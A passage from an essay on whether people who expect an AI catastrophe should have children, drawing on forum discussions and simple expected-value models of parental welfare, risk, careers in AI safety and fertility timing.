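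The example gives a 54 percent chance of dying before fifteen, which is close to the historical figure, but the deaths come at different ages. If Scott Alexander's figure of 40 percent before the age of five is typical, most of the children who died before fifteen in the past died before five. At a constant 5 percent a year, only about 23 percent would die before five. A child facing the AI risk would therefore have more years of childhood, on average, than a child facing the diseases of the past.

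The antinatalist who raised the cancer comparison answered that parents in the past assumed their children would grow up and have children of their own. That assumption was reasonable for some of their children but not all, since a couple with several could expect at least one to die early.

The better reply is that an AI catastrophe would kill a family's children together, whereas smallpox killed them separately. Suppose a couple have three children, each with a 50 percent chance of dying young. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three die is 12.5 percent (0.5³). If a single catastrophe would kill all three or none, the chance is 50 percent. The expected number of survivors is 1.5 in both cases.

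The difference matters greatly to the parents, who will very probably have a child left if the risks are independent. It matters much less to fairness, because each child has the same 50 percent chance of surviving in both cases. The shared risk is even better for the children in one respect, because a survivor will not have lost a sibling, whereas a survivor of independent risks has a 75 percent chance of having lost at least one of the other two.

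The historical comparison shows that parents have had children when facing odds like these, and that few people today think those parents wronged their children. But it is a weaker guide to what anyone should do now, because those parents had no safer century to compare with their own.

### What to tell the children

Children already born have to grow up with parents who expect an AI catastrophe. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not hide the danger from his children, any more than he would hide the risk of nuclear war. But he saw no use in dwelling on it or telling a child "you may not get to grow up", since that would only distress them. A reader who knew of no concrete policy for telling children asked how and when he would do it. Another reader, who was not a parent, answered that every child learns about death anyway, and that many have grown up with war or the threat of it.

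One of Wise's children became interested in human extinction after learning about the dinosaurs, and used to look out the window for asteroids. The family has occasionally talked about AI and somewhat more about biological risks, but the children can't really grasp anything worse than the COVID-19 pandemic. Wise thinks they worry more about climate change and pandas losing their habitat, because they have heard more about those problems outside the family.

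A comment under Mowshowitz's post is probably hers, because it tells the same asteroid story. The commenter thought young children mind their own death and being separated from people they love, and might even find some comfort in everyone dying together. Learning about death had apparently led to little more than some tears at bedtime. When an eight-year-old asked whether humans would go extinct in her lifetime, the commenter's husband said definitely not, because if she was alive, humans weren't extinct yet. The child told him this did not make her feel better.

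An EA Forum user, adekcz, warned effective altruists that they could easily traumatize their own children with talk of the apocalypse, as some religious groups and parts of the climate movement had done. adekcz quoted a passage saying that early exposure to climate-related stress may cause lasting problems with memory, attention and behaviour, but called the warning a random thought and reported having spent "effectively 0 minutes" on child psychology. The evidence is also indirect, since climate-related stress can include living through a flood, which is very different from hearing parents discuss AI. Still, adekcz made a sensible suggestion that people worried about AI could write guides for parents on talking to children, as climate activists have done.

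Keeping quiet may not be enough if the parents are frightened. Molly Kinder, the mother in the CNN report, told Shammas that from the moment she had children her "number one task" was to nurture them and keep them alive. A parent who feels that way and believes the warnings will struggle to hide the fear. One LessWrong commenter, replying to the parent of the nine- and seven-year-old, agreed that it is bad to raise a child amid extreme anxiety and advised people not to, while admitting this is easier said than done. In *What We Tell Our Kids About AI*, Karnal and Kreiter (2026) worry that people will become so consumed by what might go wrong that they stop noticing what is starting to go right.

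Parents' anxiety harms the child whether or not their forecast is correct. If they put p(doom) at 10 percent and raise a child in dread, then by their own estimate there is a 90 percent chance that the child will grow up having been frightened for nothing. If the catastrophe does come, the dread will have spoiled part of a short life, and the case for having the child depended on those years being happy.

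Wise has changed what her family does more than what it says. The children still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they would not be happier out of it. But she tries to put enjoying the present ahead of preparing for the future, with more hugs and more travel, even when the children miss class. If they do grow up, they will have missed only a few weeks of school.

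## What it means for the parents, their work and the timing

A couple may believe that even a short life would be good for the child and still hesitate for their own sake. The hardest part of parenthood comes first, so if AI ends the world in a few years, they may go through the pregnancy and the sleepless nights but miss most of what they were hoping for.

### The first years

One commenter in the first LessWrong thread suspected that hope for the future matters more to parents than to children. The commenter wrote that the rewards of parenthood start high and grow with time, but the difficulty is "frontloaded", so would-be parents should estimate when the rewards overtake the difficulty and base their decision on that.

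Parents in these communities describe hard beginnings. In a podcast discussion of pregnancy with Robert Wiblin, Luisa Rodriguez, then in her third trimester, said a lot of people spend six months or more having "an absolutely terrible time", though she was still extremely excited to have a child. In *Why do EAs have children*, an EA Forum discussion, a mother calls the first three months "literally torture" for whoever gets up at night to feed the baby. Her delivery was also dangerous, and she or the baby might have died without a good hospital.

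The LessWrong commenter who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was having a child that year, despite being among the most pessimistic forecasters. The commenter still thought the timing argument was sound for some people, because new parents tend to live in a way that they can keep up for a year or three but not forever. Someone who assigns a substantial probability to disaster within two years therefore has a good reason not to spend those years pregnant or with an infant.

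Another member, who already had one child, gave shorter timelines as the reason for not having a second. Their estimate had gone from a 30 percent chance by 2040 to more than 70 percent, and had shortened again since. They worked on reducing AI risk and thought another child would get in the way. (This may be the same parent who told the EA Forum about putting off a second child indefinitely.)

Others found that the rewards came much sooner than they expected. Before having children, one parent assumed that it would not be worth it if the world ended within a few years. A month after the first birth, the parent had a sudden, deep feeling that it would have been worth it even if the world ended the next day. The parent was expecting a second baby at the time of writing. Sam Altman told Bloomberg TV that he felt a "neurochemical change" in the first hour and that fatherhood had "totally rewired"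 his priorities (quoted in Fortune, 2025). However, Altman did not have to go through pregnancy, and he can afford as much help as he wants.

It is hard to know how typical these parents are. They chose to write or speak about their families, and parents seldom say publicly that they regret having a child, partly because the child might read it one day. Having a baby also changes the priorities by which parents judge the decision. Their feelings about it are still real, but a couple deciding whether to have a child can't know whether they will feel the same way.

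### When the good years outweigh the bad

If a catastrophe came early in a child's life, the hard first years could outweigh the good ones for the parent. Suppose, using invented values and leaving out the child's own welfare, that each of the first two years counts −2 for the parent and each later year counts +1. With no risk of catastrophe, the parent is at −4 after two years and breaks even after six.

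Now add a constant annual risk r, and let s = 1 − r be the chance of getting through any one year. The chance of completing year n is sⁿ, so the expected cost of the first two years is 2(s + s²). If the later years have no end date, their expected value is s³ + s⁴ + s⁵ and so on, which adds up to s³/(1 − s). The parent breaks even when

s³/(1 − s) = 2(s + s²).

Dividing both sides by s and multiplying by (1 − s) gives s² = 2(1 − s²), so s² = 2/3. That makes s about 0.816 and the annual risk about 18 percent. At that rate, the chance of a catastrophe within five years is about 64 percent.

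| Annual risk | Chance of catastrophe within five years | Expected total for the parent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | +13.4 |
| 10% | 41% | +3.9 |
| 20% | 67% | −0.3 |
| 30% | 83% | −1.2 |

Few forecasts imply an annual risk above 18 percent, which would require a chance of nearly 90 percent over ten years. The most hopeful reading of Nate Soares's forecast is a 50 percent chance over ten years, or about 6.7 percent a year if the risk is spread evenly.

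The assumption that the good years go on forever affects the threshold less than it might seem to. Counting only the eighteen years of childhood lowers it to just under 18 percent. The value of the early years matters far more. If each is worth −1, the threshold rises to about 29 percent, and if each is worth −4, it falls to about 11 percent. If the early years are good on balance, as they were for the parent who felt after a month that it had been worth it, no level of risk makes the total negative.

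Two people with the same forecast can reasonably reach different answers because only one of them expects to enjoy having a baby. They would learn more about whether they would enjoy it from looking after a friend's infant for a weekend than from another month of reading about AI timelines. One parent on the EA Forum recommended babysitting young relatives, saying that many effective altruists almost never meet children and so do not know how much fun they are.

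### Fear for the child

The example also leaves out fear. When one LessWrong commenter called having a child "a freeroll", another, who had no children, objected that people suffer much more if they expect their child to die as well as themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Mourning a life without AI* made a similar point. They expected a baby to bring out strong protective instincts, and did not want to feel helpless to defend it from a misaligned superintelligence. Caring for the baby would also leave them less time for the little they could do to prevent the disaster.

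A parent whose first child was three months old described much the same feeling in a comment on *Raising children on the eve of AI*. They had not anticipated the "psychological weight" of badly wanting to give their daughter a good world and feeling unable to.

The parent in the first thread who had pointed out that all children eventually die did not mourn their daughter when they looked at her, and saw no reason to dwell on her death "if it isn't imminent and if I can't do much about it". That is good advice for someone with long timelines, but less helpful to the person who asked, who feared that the death was imminent.

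Another commenter thought the dread came largely from the forums, where people start to feel what everyone else seems to feel, and recommended stepping back. That might well help a parent who has absorbed the mood without examining the forecast, but it won't remove the fear of someone who has examined it and still expects the worst.

A third answer is to accept the grief. The person who gave this answer compared the situation to losing a war, would rather lose it with "one more child I love" on the team, and thought having a child who might die at ten or twenty was a valid choice. They were not having a family themselves, because they lacked time and couldn't afford childcare, but would strongly consider it with a million dollars. People who remain childless still fear for their partners, parents and friends, though they avoid the additional fear for a child.

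That additional fear can change the result of the example. If dread halves the value of every later year to +0.5, a parent who faces no real risk breaks even after ten years instead of six. With a real risk, the threshold for annual risk drops from about 18 percent to about 11. People who know they are prone to severe worry therefore have more reason to hesitate than people who aren't, even if their forecasts are the same.

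### Work on AI safety

People who work on preventing the catastrophe face a further difficulty, since caring for a baby takes time away from that work. When Zvi Mowshowitz made his exception for a very small number of people, he told the reader that, of the names he had in mind, "yours is not one of them". *Should you have children?*, a round-up of LessWrong posts on family planning, infers that for anyone there must be some combination of a bad enough future and a great enough ability to improve it at which he would advise against children. He does not say where that threshold lies, but his remark at least discourages readers from assuming they are above it.

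Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, debated the conflict in February 2021. The organizers considered the conversation delicate and did not record it, but the announcement, *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk* (existential risk), summarizes both positions. Habryka thought that reducing the risk would take ambitious, world-scale plans, and had a sense that people tend to stop attempting ambitious things once they have children. Children also leave them less free to change plans or try experiments.

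Salamon answered that most human activity is "fake", meaning that it appears to be about one thing but is driven by something else. For example, someone may appear to be working on AI risk while mostly trying to avoid feeling afraid. She thought that work gets much better results when it is less fake, especially on a problem as confusing as AI. She also suspected that almost everyone has a deep desire for children, and that most people are more likely to do something real if they follow that desire.

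Both positions began as hunches, and one commenter asked for data. Another spent about an hour researching Forbes's 2020 list of the world's most powerful women. Of the 95 with available information, 25 (26 percent) had no children, compared with about 15 percent of American women. One participant guessed that the effect was much larger, and that having children cuts a woman's chance of a major achievement by at least 40 percent, but was much less sure about men.

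The Forbes figures do not support a number like that. The list covers many countries, some of the women may have children later, and women who already cared most about their careers may have been more likely to forgo children. On the other side, someone who had looked into hundreds of historically important people found that the politicians and entrepreneurs nearly always had children. This proves little, because nearly everyone has children; another commenter estimated that only about 7 percent of people are childless by choice. Many of the famous fathers also left the childcare to their wives. One commenter suggested studying people who wanted children and could not have them, because their ambition would not explain their childlessness, but nobody in the discussion had such a study.

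The average effect of children on their parents' work is more uncertain than how that effect is divided between the parents. One participant thought it hard for two people to raise children while both pursue intense careers, but no problem if only one does. A woman working on existential risk wrote that she was terrified by the story of Laura Fermi, whose scientific career ended when she married Enrico Fermi. A couple who both work on AI safety would do well to agree on how to share childcare, including at night, before they discuss whether parenthood is compatible with ambition.

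Salamon returned to the subject in *What should you change in response to an “emergency”?* (2022). She argued that skipping sleep makes sense if the emergency will be over in five hours, but not if it will last a year. The right response also depends on whether people know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage can sensibly give up a lot to pay it, but when nobody understands the problem accurately, people do better to maintain their general abilities. She thought AI risk was this kind of emergency, and would not have been too surprised if the most dangerous period came in a couple of years or in more than thirty.

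Salamon was therefore "actively not excited" about people setting aside their wish for children because they thought AI risk required it. She feared that putting aside one's deepest goals damages one's ability to care about anything, though she called this probably the hardest of her opinions to justify. One effective altruist's account fits her view. This person had been resisting having children and felt bad all the time, then realized that a single lapse of willpower would be enough to have one, so it seemed better to plan for the lapse. Salamon's argument is weaker for someone with a well-defined project that has to be finished within two years.

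Julia Wise is also unpersuaded that parenthood makes people more productive or motivated, especially mothers. She thinks it is valid for people to make major personal decisions as they like, even if their work suffers somewhat, and also valid for them to put the work ahead of personal fulfilment. One compromise is to spend a lot of money on childcare. She warns against a norm of seeing people as dedicated because they give up having children, which she thinks would be corrosive for the field.

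Parents' reports conflict here too. One LessWrong commenter felt more motivated to work on existential risk because a catastrophe that came too late to affect the commenter might still affect their children. A parent on the EA Forum had instead become more open to helping people in the short term.

Some effective altruists have tried to answer the objection about lost work by counting the good the children might do. One EA Forum post argued that even a small chance of raising an outstanding effective altruist could justify five to ten years of substantially lower productivity. A commenter replied that organizing university groups would reach far more people for the same time and money, and mentioned that some people discount future work by more than 10 percent a year. At 10 percent, a contribution 25 years away is worth about 9 percent of the same contribution today.

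Short timelines weaken the argument further. A baby born in 2026 will be 22 in 2048, long after the period that people in this debate fear most, so anyone hoping to raise an alignment researcher must assume that alignment will still need work then. Other commenters objected to the whole approach. One warned that a parent who justifies having a child by a small chance of great impact may harm their relationship or the child's mental health. Another worried about sorting children into successes and failures. Several preferred the simpler rule that people should have children if they want them and not if they don't.

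### Waiting a few years

A couple who are unsure can also wait. This is appealing if the next few years will settle much of the uncertainty, because they could then decide with a better forecast and would not have to care for an infant during the dangerous years.

Waiting to have children reduces the chance of conceiving. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists estimates that about one in four women in their twenties and early thirties who are trying to conceive will do so in any one menstrual cycle, compared with about one in ten by age 40. By 45, natural pregnancy is unlikely. If every couple had the average chance in each cycle, about 97 percent of the younger group would conceive within twelve cycles (1 − 0.75¹²), compared with about 72 percent of the older group (1 − 0.9¹²). The true figures are lower because some couples have a much smaller chance than average. Miscarriage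 is also more common at 40. Younger couples can't count on conceiving on schedule either. Scott Alexander's *In The Long Run, We're All Dad* opens in February 2023 in the waiting room of a San Francisco fertility clinic, where he is holding a sample.

The invented values from before can show when waiting is better. The eighteen years of childhood, the only years counted here, come to +12 if all goes well (2 × −2 plus 16 × 1). Suppose a catastrophe will come either in exactly two years, with probability p, or never, and that a couple who wait have a chance f of losing the ability to conceive. A child now is worth +12 if the world survives and −4 if it doesn't. Waiting is worth 12(1 − f) if the world survives and nothing if it doesn't. Waiting is therefore better when 4p is larger than 12f(1 − p).

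For a couple in their twenties, f might be 5 percent, so waiting is better if p is above about 13 percent. For a couple near 40, f might be 30 percent, so waiting is better only if p is above about 47 percent. For either couple, having no children at all is better only if p is above 75 percent. So the commenter's warning against spending two dangerous years with an infant is a much better reason to postpone a child than to rule one out.

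The danger may not pass after two years. The forecast may shift to a later date, and the couple will face the same choice when they are older. The effective altruist who planned for a lapse of willpower recalled that for them and their partner "it was never the right time", and eventually made a spreadsheet of what each of them wanted from having children.

Some people hope to have children after AGI. One commenter in *Should you have children?* reasoned that anyone with short timelines should expect a superintelligent AI to improve fertility later in life. If so, f is close to zero and waiting does little harm. But this works only if the AI arrives and goes well. If progress stalls for fifteen years, the couple will have waited for a treatment that does not exist, and they will have no family in the ordinary future where they most needed one.

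The commenter who described the difficulty of parenthood as frontloaded drew the opposite conclusion, that people who are going to have children should probably have them sooner. They would have more of the good years, and older children would need less attention if AI began to change the world quickly. If a couple expect catastrophe in exactly ten years, a child born now brings them a total of +4 on the values above, while one born in five years brings −1.
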